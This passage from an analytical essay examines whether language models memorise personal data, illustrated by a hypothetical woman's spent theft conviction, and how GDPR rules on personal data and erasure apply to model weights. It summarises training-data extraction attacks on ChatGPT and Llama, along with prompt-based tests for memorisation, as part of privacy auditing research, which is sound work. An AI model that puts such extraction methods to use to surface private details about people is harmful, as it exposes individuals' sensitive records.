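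A correct full date of birth would be much better evidence of memorisation, since a random guess has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right. But dates of birth were among the details on which GPT-4o did worst. The study therefore shows that a chatbot can describe strangers surprisingly well from their names, but gives little evidence that it memorised facts about them individually.

Criminal records raise a further difficulty because a model can be right about nearly everyone by answering that they have none. Eight participants asked how many people they had killed, and seven said the answer was correct. It was presumably zero, which was also the usual answer in the tests on famous people. An unprompted answer that Marta K. was convicted of theft would therefore be stronger evidence of memorisation than her correct eye colour. The list of details did include convictions, but participants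 tended to avoid sensitive details, and an audit of people with old convictions would be far more informative.

An extraction test would have to distinguish between people who share a name. If three women are called Marta K., the tester can add the intended woman's town to the prompt, but that detail may lead the model to produce a stereotype of people who live there.

### When a hit counts as evidence

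A correct answer is evidence that a model has memorised a personal detail only if the model wouldn't have given that answer without training on that detail. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd test in which the model has to repeat a sentence from the question. The model succeeds just as often with sentences it never trained on.

Less obvious tests can fail in the same way. An earlier research team used an automated search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence, and took a short enough prompt as proof of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 and found a short enough prompt for a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training.

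Their remedy is to run every test on comparable material that the model can't have memorised. If N such controls go through the same procedure, the evidence that a suspected text is memorised is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

To test whether the model memorised the report about Marta K., a tester could collect 99 local newspaper reports of minor thefts published after the model's training ended, and measure how readily the model predicts the offence in each. If none of them scores as high as the report about her, p is 1/100. If four do, p is 5/100, and the evidence of memorisation is weaker. The controls have to resemble her report closely, so a set of 99 football results would not be a valid comparison.

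If 10,000 people who appear nowhere in the training data were tested at a 1% false-positive threshold, about 100 would get a false hit. A regulator screening a whole court archive would therefore need a stricter threshold than one investigating a single complaint.

With good controls, the method can detect memorisation that no user would ever encounter. Cooper and colleagues studied whole books with the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model and found that a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model had only a 10⁻²¹ chance of writing it. At a billion attempts per second, that passage would take about 30,000 years to appear on average. They therefore propose calling text extractable only if it passes the comparison and someone could almost certainly obtain it with a realistic number of queries.

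### Why a miss is weak evidence

A higher score for the report about Marta K. than for the controls can be evidence that the model memorised it, but the lack of a higher score doesn't rule that out. The model may have retained the report in a form that this question doesn't bring out.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much memorised text the usual test can miss. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT, which the model had certainly memorised, then gave it the beginning of each and asked for the last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly and came close on another 4%. A related model with less chat training completed 75%. An auditor who had used only this test, and only on ChatGPT, would have concluded that it had memorised almost none of this text.

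Even in models without chat training, extraction depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Carlini and colleagues obtained 273 memorised examples by prompting a model with short openings taken from web text. They could not reliably reproduce any of these examples with the same openings, but the model reproduced nearly all of them when given all the text that came before the memorised part.

Chance adds to the problem, as the sampling formula given earlier implies, and so does strict scoring. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that many outputs scored as failures are near copies of the passage.

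Failed attempts to extract a detail still have some value. If a regulator asks a chatbot about Marta K. in several hundred natural ways and it never mentions the theft, it is unlikely to mention it to an employer who asks once. That is useful to her, but it may change if somebody finds a better question or the company changes how the chatbot answers.

### If the asker already has the article

Most of these tests require the tester to know the answer. A natural objection is that they reveal no risk, since only someone who has the article can run them, and that person learns nothing when the model completes it.

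The objection is partly right, because Hubble's models recovered much less when given only a name. Researchers who report continuation test results as a privacy leak should say how much of the text they supplied.

But the tester often needs the article only to check the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may get a correct answer without the article, even if they cannot verify it.

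Many people also have part of a story. Nikkei makes the openings of its articles free to read, and a former neighbour may remember the town and the year. The anonymised article about the Belgian doctor G. is a more troubling example. For a model trained on the original, it is a long prompt with one detail missing, which is close to the condition in which Hubble's models did best. The model might fill in the name that the court had ordered the newspaper to remove.

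The objection also gets weaker as the original pages disappear. A model that repeats a report adds little while the report is easy to find with a search. Once the newspaper has deleted it and search engines have delisted the copies, most people who might ask the model about it will not have the article.

Marta K. herself would run the test to get evidence to put before the company or a regulator, since she already knows what the court decided in 2011. Her knowledge of the case also lets her choose the questions and recognise a correct answer.

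## Whether a trained model itself contains personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR gives Marta K. a right to have personal data about her erased, so what she can ask of an AI company depends on where it holds such data. Its training files contain the reports of her theft if a crawler collected them. A user's question about her contains her name, and an answer that mentions the theft is also information about her. Few people dispute this, but there is disagreement about whether the model's weights contain personal data too. If they do not, the company may have to delete the reports from its files and the answer from a chat log, but her right to erasure does not cover the model, which can produce the same answer again.

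The question also matters to people who have never trained a model. Under the GDPR, even storing personal data counts as processing, so if a model contains personal data, a company that downloads it would need a legal basis for keeping it, such as consent or a legitimate interest. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) draw this conclusion for any model from which someone can retrieve memorised personal data, and they apply it to researchers who share models on public platforms.

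### The Hamburg authority's argument

The best-known case for the opposite view is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority. The authority argues that the model itself stores no personal data. It distinguishes the model from the whole system, such as a chatbot, which also has an interface, filters and often a web search. It accepts that the whole system processes personal data when they appear in a question or an answer.

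The authority argues that models break text into tokens and that the weights record only how those tokens relate to one another. In its view, nobody can find a person's record among the weights, or adjust particular weights without risking damage to the rest of the model. Researchers have made models reproduce personal details, but the authority thinks this takes disproportionate effort and may be illegal, in which case it does not count under the law.

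The authority concludes that storing a model on a server is not processing, and that people can demand access, correction or erasure only for the system's inputs and outputs. It also concludes that a developer's unlawful training does not make it unlawful for others to use the model. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar view in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

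### Tokens and names

The Hamburg authority's example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A model splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". After "Mü", its weights make "ller" more probable than "he", which would produce "Mühe" ("effort"). The difference in probability is a fact about the German language rather than about anyone called Mia Müller.

That is true of two neighbouring fragments, but a model computes each token from all the text before it. For Marta K., the answer depends on whether "theft" is more probable after "Marta K. was convicted of" than after the same words with a similar name. In the invented scores used earlier to explain Staufer's test, it was about three times as probable. No rule of language explains such a difference. If the difference comes from the reports about her, it is information about her, even though no single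 token is. In the same way, a newspaper article can be information about a person even though none of its letters is.

The authority also argues that the kinds of information the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers, all serve to point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, and that tokens do not. But the Court's test is broader than this, because information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court drew attention to the word "or" and said that examining the content can be enough. The content of the link between Marta K. and theft is about her, even though nobody designed the link to identify her.

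The authority rejects the comparison some people make between a model and an encrypted file, because a key restores an encrypted text completely and no key restores a model's training data. Nolte and colleagues compare models to JPEG and MP3 files, which can be personal data although nobody can read them directly. This comparison has the same weakness, because the right software always returns the same picture, whereas a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. However, the authority's argument shows only that a model is not a complete copy of its training data, and a model that has lost almost all of that text could still retain one person's criminal conviction.

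### Personal data without a record

The authority is right that the weights contain no entry for Marta K. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, agrees that models don't usually contain records that somebody could isolate. But information about a person can exist without a record. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of a company that publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Neither document lists the sixth engineer's salary, but anyone with both can work out that it is €70,000.

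Nolte and colleagues tried to show more directly that weights store facts about people. They edited selected weights in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Before the edit, the model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". Afterwards, it completed it with "Macron". Its answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower did not change, which suggests that an edit can change one fact without ruining the model.

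But when the researchers asked about the president in different words, the edited model still answered "Trump". The experiment therefore shows that particular weights influence a particular answer, not that anyone can find everything a model retains about a person. The American president also appears in vastly more documents than Marta K., who appears in 43.

Their reply to the comparison with a statistical report is more convincing. A user can give a chatbot a name and get back a sentence about that person, which is impossible with such a report. But they overstate their case in suggesting that GPT probably contains information about anyone whose details were on a website. In the Hubble experiment, a single copy of a biography left almost no detectable trace. A model can contain personal data about some people and nothing about most of the others in its training text.

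### How much effort counts as too much

The CJEU held in *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, that a way of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The Hamburg authority thinks attacks on language models probably don't count under this test. They require expertise, and an attacker needs the training data, which developers rarely publish, to tell whether an output is memorised or invented. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT reportedly cost $200, but the authority objects that this covered only 25 million queries, not the researchers' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It adds that deliberately bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany.

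This is a fair description of mass extraction by strangers, but not of an employer typing an applicant's name into a chatbot, which takes seconds and is legal. The employer only wants an answer, and Marta K. knows what the court decided, so neither needs the training data.

The EDPB's guidelines count a technique as a means of identification only if its results are accurate and certain enough for somebody to distinguish people and treat them differently. In one of their examples, somebody infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation, but only one of the inferences is reliable and there is no way to tell which. The guidelines say that this doesn't identify anybody. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that mixes real convictions with invented ones may not identify anybody if users can't tell which are real.

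The guidelines support the authority less on cost and legality. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and quicker, so a 2024 judgment about disproportionate effort needs rechecking. It generally assumes that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. It also says that a contract is not a legal prohibition, so a developer can't make its model anonymous by banning extraction in its terms of use.

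Other German authorities don't share Hamburg's view. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority in Baden-Württemberg accepts that numbers used to code data can identify a person.

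### The test in Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that not all such models do, and that authorities must examine each model. A model whose purpose is to provide personal data from its training is never anonymous. One example is a model trained further on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it.

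For other models, the EDPB thinks that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody intended this. It calls a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone will extract training data about a person directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. An authority must consider every means that the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access to the model, is reasonably likely to use.

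Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model fails the test if it reliably gives even one footballer's date of birth from its weights. Under the 2026 guidelines, a whole dataset likewise counts as personal data if one person in it is identifiable and the holder doesn't treat that part separately. Almost any general chatbot's model would therefore come under the GDPR. CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, summarised the opinion as meaning that the regulation "often applies" to models trained on personal data.

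The footballer's date of birth is enough to establish that the GDPR applies to the model, but it does not give Marta K. a claim, because Article 17 lets her request erasure only of data about herself. Whether the model contains data about a particular person is a separate question from whether the GDPR applies to it, though much of the debate treats the two as one.

The opinion puts the burden of proof on the developer. Authorities should look at how it selected and filtered its data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and which attacks it tried on the model. Resistance to one attack is evidence only about that attack. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that a model is anonymous, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB doesn't say how small a likelihood has to be to count as insignificant, which makes the test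 hard to apply to a model that rarely reveals personal data.

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out a procedure for applying the opinion. The developer first looks for warning signs, which include names in the training data, rare or duplicated entries, and a large number of weights compared with the amount of data. The reports about Marta K. would raise several of these. In one example, a large language model is trained on unaltered web text, and the CNIL concludes that the developer must test the model with attacks.

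The tests start with simple queries and become harder. If an easy attack succeeds, the developer may stop and assume that every kind of data in the training set is equally easy to extract, or continue testing to find out whether some kinds are better protected.

The CNIL also says that using a system built on a model that contains personal data may fall outside the GDPR if users can't access the model and attack tests show that the likelihood of obtaining personal data through the system is insignificant. A company whose staff use such a chatbot would then have no duties regarding what the weights contain, but the provider that holds the model still would. This division is sensible, though it depends heavily on tests that a new attack can make outdated. If someone later extracts personal data, the provider may have to report a data breach to the CNIL within 72 hours.

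### The same data in different hands

The Hamburg authority and its critics mostly argue about what a model is. The CJEU has since made it clearer that whether data is personal can also depend on who has it. *EDPS v SRB* arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them comments would be shared with Deloitte.

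According to the CJEU's press release on the SRB judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". Comments may be anonymous for a recipient who can't reasonably identify the people who wrote them. But the SRB could identify those people when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

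The comparison with a language model is imperfect, because Deloitte had the comments but not the names, whereas a chatbot user typically has the name but not the detail. Those with access to a model differ mainly in how easily they can get the detail out. The developer has the weights and perhaps the training files, which would let it look up the court report and test the model with the report's exact words. A company that runs a downloaded model has the weights but not the training files, and a chatbot user can only ask questions.

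The Swiss law firm VISCHER had already proposed something similar in July 2024. Its *Language models with and without personal data* recommends judging a model from the position of the people who write the prompts and those who can see the output. On this view, the same model might contain personal data when it runs a public chatbot but not when a company uses it only to sort invoices. The EDPB likewise accepts in its opinion that an authority may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use.

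The 2026 guidelines limit how far a holder can rely on this. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to somebody who may be able to identify the people in them, the data are personal for the holder as well. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't rely on its own inability to extract data from them, because some of the people who download them will be able to. The EDPB also warns against assuming that somebody won't identify a person merely because they have no motive.

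The guidelines also describe a test for whether an inference about a person comes from that person's data. The test compares what somebody can infer about Marta K. from two models trained the same way, one on the full training data and the other on the same data without anything about her. If both models give "theft" equally often, the answer reflects general patterns, but if only the first gives it, that model relates to her.

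This is close to the counterfactual definition of memorisation, but it removes everything about the person at once, so the other agency copies can't hide the effect. It still requires training a second model. If a comparison isn't possible, the guidelines allow the holder to show that somebody could have drawn the inference from general knowledge. A developer could do this by asking the model the same question about invented names.

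The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB invited comments on them until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed rewriting the definition of personal data to reflect *EDPS v SRB*, and the National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EDPS expressed unease about this in February 2026.

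### Copies of songs and photographs

Copyright courts have had to decide whether weights can contain a copy of a work. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. OpenAI had argued, much as the Hamburg authority does, that its models stored no particular text and only reflected what they had learned from the training data as a whole. The court rejected this because simple prompts had produced the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It made no difference that the weights represented the lyrics as probabilities, because EU law protects works against reproduction "by any means and in any form". The ruling is under appeal.

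In the same month, the English High Court reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the cases were argued differently. Getty claimed that a model could be an infringing copy even if it stored no copies, as long as training it in Britain would have infringed copyright, while the Munich court had evidence that the model had output specific lyrics.

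The CJEU now has a case about a chatbot and the news, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court on 3 November in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. He thinks training a language model on protected works involves acts of reproduction, and he discusses the trained model itself separately under that heading. But he considers the questions about training hypothetical, and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on this publisher's articles. He also warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. His opinion doesn't bind the Court, and if the judges follow him on admissibility, they won't need to decide what a model's weights contain.

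The Munich ruling matters for data protection mainly because of its factual finding that a model's weights can contain the words of a song. That makes it hard to maintain that weights only ever contain general patterns of language. The parallel with copyright is limited, because a model that paraphrases the report about Marta K. may reveal her conviction without copying anything, and one that reproduces a weather report word for word may reveal nothing about anybody. Copyright law also has no equivalent of the question in *EDPS v SRB*. A detail about a person may be personal data for the developer but not for somebody else, whereas whether a song has been copied doesn't depend on who holds the copy.

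### Three models and one conviction

Suppose a model without web search includes a theft conviction in 60% of its answers about Marta K. and in 5% of its answers about invented people. The EDPB, the CNIL and Nolte and colleagues would all treat this model as containing personal data about her. The Hamburg authority would let her act only against the answers because, in its view, the model creates each one afresh. That position is not tenable here because it doesn't explain where the information came from. The question didn't mention theft and the system looked nothing up, so the information must have come from the weights.

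A model that mentions the theft once in 10,000 answers is a harder case. A user would need about 6,900 answers for an even chance of seeing it, and if a hundred employers each asked once, there would be only a 1% chance that any of them saw it. Anyone who did see it would also have trouble believing it. If the model invents some other conviction for her in nine of every 10,000 answers, only one in ten of the convictions it reports is real. Under the EDPB's guidelines, that is probably too unreliable to count. If the model mentions theft just as often for similar names, its answers aren't evidence that it contains any information about her.

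Unlike a chatbot user, somebody who has the weights can directly calculate the probability the model gives each offence, compare it with the figures for similar names, and notice that theft stands out for Marta K. The same rare answer could therefore be personal data for the developer and for anyone who downloads the model, but not for people who use the chatbot. This depends on how often such comparisons pick out the right offence for little-known people, which nobody has measured.

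A test applied to each person separately can also miss the overall effect. If a chatbot received a million questions a day about people in Marta K.'s position, it would reveal about a hundred real convictions a day, even though the likelihood of revealing any one person's conviction might count as insignificant.

If a model stores her criminal conviction but never mentions it, the reason matters. If a filter blocks the answer, the developer can switch the filter off, and the EDPB's opinion requires authorities to consider direct access to the model. The weights would then contain personal data about her, even if the CNIL considered using the filtered chatbot to be outside the GDPR. A filter offers no protection if the developer publishes the weights, since anybody can run the model without it.

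It is also possible that no known method can extract the conviction from the model. The passages that Cooper and colleagues found in Llama 3.1, which might take 30,000 years to appear, are close to this case. Someone who already had the court report could perhaps show that the model was trained on it, but would learn nothing new about Marta K. The EDPB's test and that of Nolte and colleagues both depend on what people can reasonably obtain, so, like Hamburg's, they lead to the conclusion that the model contains no personal data about her for now.

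But that result can change. Calderon and colleagues found that recent models can recall some facts only when they reason first. Under the EDPB's guidelines, anonymous data become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. If somebody finds a way in 2030 to extract the conviction, a company that kept its model private will at least know where the weights are. Copies of a published model may by then be on thousands of computers whose owners had no reason to think they held information about her.

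## Whether the right to erasure reaches a model trained on news

Suppose Marta K. asks a developer to erase her conviction from its model, and the developer accepts that the model contains it. Article 17 of the GDPR covers personal data in any form, so its wording does not distinguish a model from a paper file. Her first difficulty would be specifying what the developer should erase.

Her conviction may be in the training corpus, the weights and logged answers, and erasing it from one doesn't remove it from the others. If the company deletes all 43 reports from the corpus, the theft can still appear in answers from a model it trained last year.

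In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), CNIL, the French data protection authority, considers that people have rights over both the training data and any model that isn't anonymous. It recommends that developers tell people which of the two they understand a request to be about and what they will do in response. This matters most when a developer changes the training data but not the model. Without that explanation, a company could truthfully tell Marta K. that it had deleted the reports about her, and she would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had stopped using them.

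The corpus is the easiest of the three to deal with. Marta K. can supply the web addresses of the reports. The CNIL suggests that developers index their scraped pages by address, as Common Crawl does, so that they can find a page when somebody asks. The developer can then delete the page or remove her name from it. But the GDPR doesn't oblige developers to keep the address of every page, and a developer that hasn't kept them would have to search trillions of tokens for a name that other women may share.

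### Which organisation has to answer

The controller has the duty to erase, and the reports about Marta K. may have passed through several controllers before reaching a model. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October, describes the usual arrangements. If a developer hires a firm to collect pages according to its instructions, the firm may be only a processor, handling data on the developer's behalf, and the developer is responsible. If the developer uses a dataset that another organisation has already collected, each is in principle responsible for its own processing. Organisations that plan the scraping and the model together may be jointly responsible.

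A developer that got the reports from Common Crawl therefore can't simply refer Marta K. to Common Crawl. She would do well to write to both, because deleting the reports from the archive wouldn't remove them from the developer's copy, and other developers may download the archive later.

Many companies also build chatbots on models that someone else trained. If an answer came from documents that a third party attached to the chatbot, the CNIL says the person has to ask the third party to erase them. A user can't see who trained the model or where an answer came from, and a company may turn down a request for data it doesn't control. A controller normally has one month to respond, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous, so Marta K. could lose most of a year if she asks the wrong company a few times.

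### Three grounds for erasure

One of the six grounds for erasure in Article 17(1) is that the person has withdrawn consent, but Marta K. never gave any. The EDPB thinks consent is unlikely to work as a legal basis for web scraping, since the company has no contact with the people on the pages. Developers usually rely instead on legitimate interest, which requires that their interest is lawful, that they really need the data to pursue it, and that the person's interests don't outweigh it. Three of the other grounds could help Marta K.

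She could argue that the data are no longer necessary for the purpose for which the developer collected or processed them, since it doesn't need a report of a 2011 theft to build a chatbot. The developer could reply that this is true of nearly every page in its corpus, and it does need a great many pages. The EDPB accepts that the GDPR doesn't prohibit training on large volumes of data, as long as the developer leaves out personal data that the purpose doesn't require. Her argument is strongest against a developer that has finished training and keeps the reports with no plan to use them again.

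Her best ground is probably a successful objection under Article 21, which lets her object to processing based on legitimate interest for reasons that relate to her own situation. The developer must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. She can point to a spent conviction and the jobs she may lose. The developer has a genuine interest in a useful product, but it will find it hard to explain how information about her in particular makes its chatbot more useful.

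The EDPB's draft supports Marta K. on several points. It gives more weight to a person's interests when the data are sensitive, and it considers what people could reasonably expect. People who post a text publicly are more likely to expect others to reuse it, but the news of her conviction was published by a reporter, not by her. In one of the EDPB's examples, the balance generally favours a text model's developer who uses only freely accessible content that the data subjects have manifestly made public, limits memorisation and helps people exercise their rights. A corpus full of court reports doesn't fit this description, though the example doesn't imply that every other corpus is unlawful.

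The remaining ground for erasure is that the developer processed the data unlawfully. When the data concern a criminal conviction, this ground raises a problem that affects far more than one request.

### Convictions and the comparison with search engines

Under Article 10 of the GDPR, an organisation may process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards, so a legitimate interest isn't enough. Read literally, the article makes it unlawful for a developer to train on a crime report that names a living person, unless national law allows it. Almost every large web corpus contains such reports.

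The CJEU dealt with the same difficulty for search engines in *GC and Others*. It held that the restrictions on sensitive and criminal data bind a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a link when somebody asks it to, but needn't screen the whole web beforehand.

The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to scraping for AI training, on four conditions. The processing must resemble that of a search engine, and the developer must have collected sensitive data only incidentally, despite trying not to. It must also be difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether such data are present, and the developer must take measures to keep them from spreading. Before collection, these measures include using filters and excluding certain websites. Afterwards, the developer must delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies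 them, including when a person's request plausibly indicates that the model or its training data contain them. It must also test how well the model resists attempts to extract data, and monitor and filter the system's output. In the longer term, it should consider unlearning.

These measures concern the GDPR's special categories of data under Article 9, such as health, religion and political opinions. The EDPB mentions Article 10, which covers criminal convictions, when it warns that the ruling gives nobody a general exemption, but it doesn't say what a developer must do about them. It would be strange to demand less for convictions, since *GC* dealt with both kinds of data and a developer that deletes a diagnosis on request has no good reason to keep a spent conviction.

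The comparison with search engines has a weakness that helps Marta K. The CJEU let search engines wait for a request because they can act on one by removing the link. A developer that says it can't remove anything from its weights after training lacks that ability, so it can't excuse its collection by promising to deal with requests later and then refuse them as impossible. The EDPB avoids this contradiction by accepting output filters for now, but it acknowledges in the same draft that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model.

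### Freedom of expression and journalism

Under Article 17(3), the right to erasure doesn't apply where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. This includes the public's freedom to receive information, so a developer needn't be a publisher to invoke it. It could reasonably refuse to remove a serving politician's conviction for fraud. For Marta K., the factors that courts use in delisting cases favour removal, and the newspapers would still keep their articles. The developer may have a further argument if it can't remove the association between her name and the theft without making the model less reliable about other people's cases. Removal would then restrict public information more than when a search engine removes a link for one name.

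Article 85 goes further by requiring member states to exempt processing for journalistic purposes from many of the GDPR's rules where this is necessary to reconcile privacy with free expression. The exemptions differ from country to country, but they are why a newspaper can print a person's conviction without asking them. A developer might claim the same protection on the grounds that it trains its model on journalism and its chatbot passes information on to the public.

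The CJEU has defined journalism broadly enough to make the claim worth considering. In 2008 it ruled on two Finnish companies, Satakunnan Markkinapörssi and Satamedia, that published the income and assets of about 1.2 million people from public tax records and let customers look people up by text message. It held that this could count as journalism if the only object was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, in any medium and for profit or not. But the Finnish courts then decided that publishing the raw data on such a scale was not journalism, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this in 2017.

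In *Costeja*, the CJEU said that a publisher may benefit from the journalism exemption but that a search engine apparently can't. Google claimed the exemption again in the English case of NT1 and NT2, and Mr Justice Warby rejected the argument because treating all communication as journalism would make the word meaningless. A general chatbot is even further from journalism than Google's results page, because nobody at the company decides that the public should hear about Marta K. or checks whether the story is still accurate.

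A regional newspaper that trains a model on its own archive has a better case. The work is plausibly journalistic if only its reporters use the model, to research new articles. A chatbot that tells paying subscribers about their neighbours looks more like the Finnish text-message service.

Article 17(3) also protects research and statistics if erasure would make their aims impossible or seriously impair them. A university could invoke this for a model it built to study language. A company can't easily claim that its commercial chatbot is statistics, because the GDPR's recitals describe the result of statistical work as aggregate data that nobody uses to make decisions about an individual. Another exception covers legal claims. A developer that publishers are suing over its training data may need to keep copies of their articles as evidence, but that doesn't require training another model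 on them.

### Finding one person in the weights

Even if Marta K. has a good ground for erasure, the developer may reply that it can't find her in the model. Under Article 11, a controller needn't collect or keep extra information just to identify people for GDPR compliance. If it demonstrates that it can't identify the person, most of the data subject's rights, including erasure, don't apply unless the person provides information that makes identification possible. Article 12(2) also requires the controller to demonstrate this before it can refuse a request.

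In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) quote the CNIL as saying that it "does not seem possible today" for a controller to identify a particular person in a model. They warn that developers could use this view to avoid requests altogether.

The danger is real, but the shortened quotation overstates the CNIL's position. The full sentence says that a controller generally can't find *all* the memorised data about a person unless the person supplies more information, so the controller may still be able to find some of it. The CNIL expects a developer that still has its training data to look for the person there first, then test whether the model reproduces what it finds. A developer that no longer has the data should test the model with carefully chosen prompts. People can also send prompts that they believe reveal their data, such as the start of a website article for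 the model to complete.

Marta K. can provide her full name, her town, the web addresses of the reports and several prompts that produced the word "theft". If a developer still claimed it couldn't identify her, it would have to explain why it hadn't run those prompts itself. If the tests are inconclusive, the CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may still have memorised training data about them.

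Grasshoff and colleagues raise another objection to such tests. Article 11 is meant to spare people from having a controller gather more data about them, and an attack on a model may bring up personal details about strangers. This is a good reason not to generate millions of pages in search of one woman, but a much weaker reason not to ask a few hundred questions that contain her name. Other women with the same name may still appear in the answers, so the developer should limit who sees the results and delete them afterwards.

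A developer also has some incentive not to keep its training data. The CNIL says developers don't have to keep the data just to answer future requests, and a developer without it will find it harder to locate a particular person's details. The developer would still have to document its sources, because the GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they comply.

### Whether she can demand retraining

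Once the developer has found the conviction, it has to change or replace the model's weights. Training a new model without the reports is the surest method but by far the most expensive. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether one person can require the developer to do this.

Bjørn Aslak Juliussen and two co-authors argued in 2023 that the right to erasure lets a person request full retraining of a model. Grasshoff and colleagues quote their reasoning that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a theoretically proven guarantee, so a request for it "has a legal basis in Art. 17". The CNIL disagrees, and considers the complexity and cost of a measure along with the sensitivity of the data, the risk to the person and the company's freedom to conduct a business. In one of its examples, a language model built from public sources correctly outputs the offices that certain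 public figures hold. If one of them asks for erasure, the CNIL says the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so costly.

Grasshoff and colleagues set the two positions side by side but don't mention that the request in the CNIL's example comes from a public figure, who wants to remove a correct statement about a public office. That claim would be weak even if retraining were free. The CNIL's next example is closer to Marta K.'s situation. An insurance model trained on real cases reveals the financial settlement of a private person's claim, and the developer must in principle propose a solution. The guidance therefore leaves developers some choice of remedy but no general right to refuse whenever retraining is expensive.

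The text of the GDPR supports Juliussen and his co-authors more than the CNIL admits. The exceptions in Article 17(3) don't include cost. Articles 17(2) and 19 mention cost and effort, but only as limits on the duty to tell other organisations about an erasure. The CNIL brings cost into the assessment by treating erasure as mainly a consequence of the right to object, where the developer can put forward compelling grounds of its own. This works when Marta K. relies on an objection, but less well when she shows that the developer had no right to process her conviction in the first place, because that ground involves no such balancing.

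In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said that authorities could order a developer to delete the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the entire dataset or the model itself. It also said that any such order must be proportionate. An order to delete a model with millions of users because of 43 crime reports would be disproportionate.

Juliussen's argument also goes further than the law requires. Article 17 requires the erasure of personal data, but not mathematical proof that the model is identical to one trained without them. Under the EDPB's test, a model no longer contains data about Marta K. once the likelihood that anybody could extract them is insignificant. If a cheaper change to the weights than retraining achieves that, her right to erasure is met. If none does, the case for retraining becomes much stronger.

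Retraining also costs less per request when a developer handles requests together. Suppose it costs €50 million, an invented figure. No authority would order that for one spent conviction, but spread over 10,000 successful requests it comes to €5,000 each. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining for groups of requests and suggests output filters in the meantime. Developers train new models regularly anyway, so Marta K. can reasonably demand that the next one not use the reports. Excluding them costs the developer very little, provided it also recognises the agency copies when its crawler finds them again. This doesn't change the current model, which may stay in use for years.

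### Copies that nobody can trace

A developer that changes its model may already have given the old version to others. Grasshoff and colleagues explain that what it must do about those copies depends on how it distributed the model. If customers only send questions to a model on the developer's computers, updating that model is enough. If the developer supplied the model to particular companies, Article 19 requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The CNIL adds that the developer should provide an updated version and, if necessary, require customers by contract to use it.

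Article 17(2) requires a developer that has published a model's weights to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure request. Meta's Llama models have been downloaded over a billion times. Many of those downloads are surely repeats, but Meta couldn't write to everyone who has a copy. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, like those in other software. However, the files are many gigabytes in size, and nobody can force people who have downloaded a model to install the new version.

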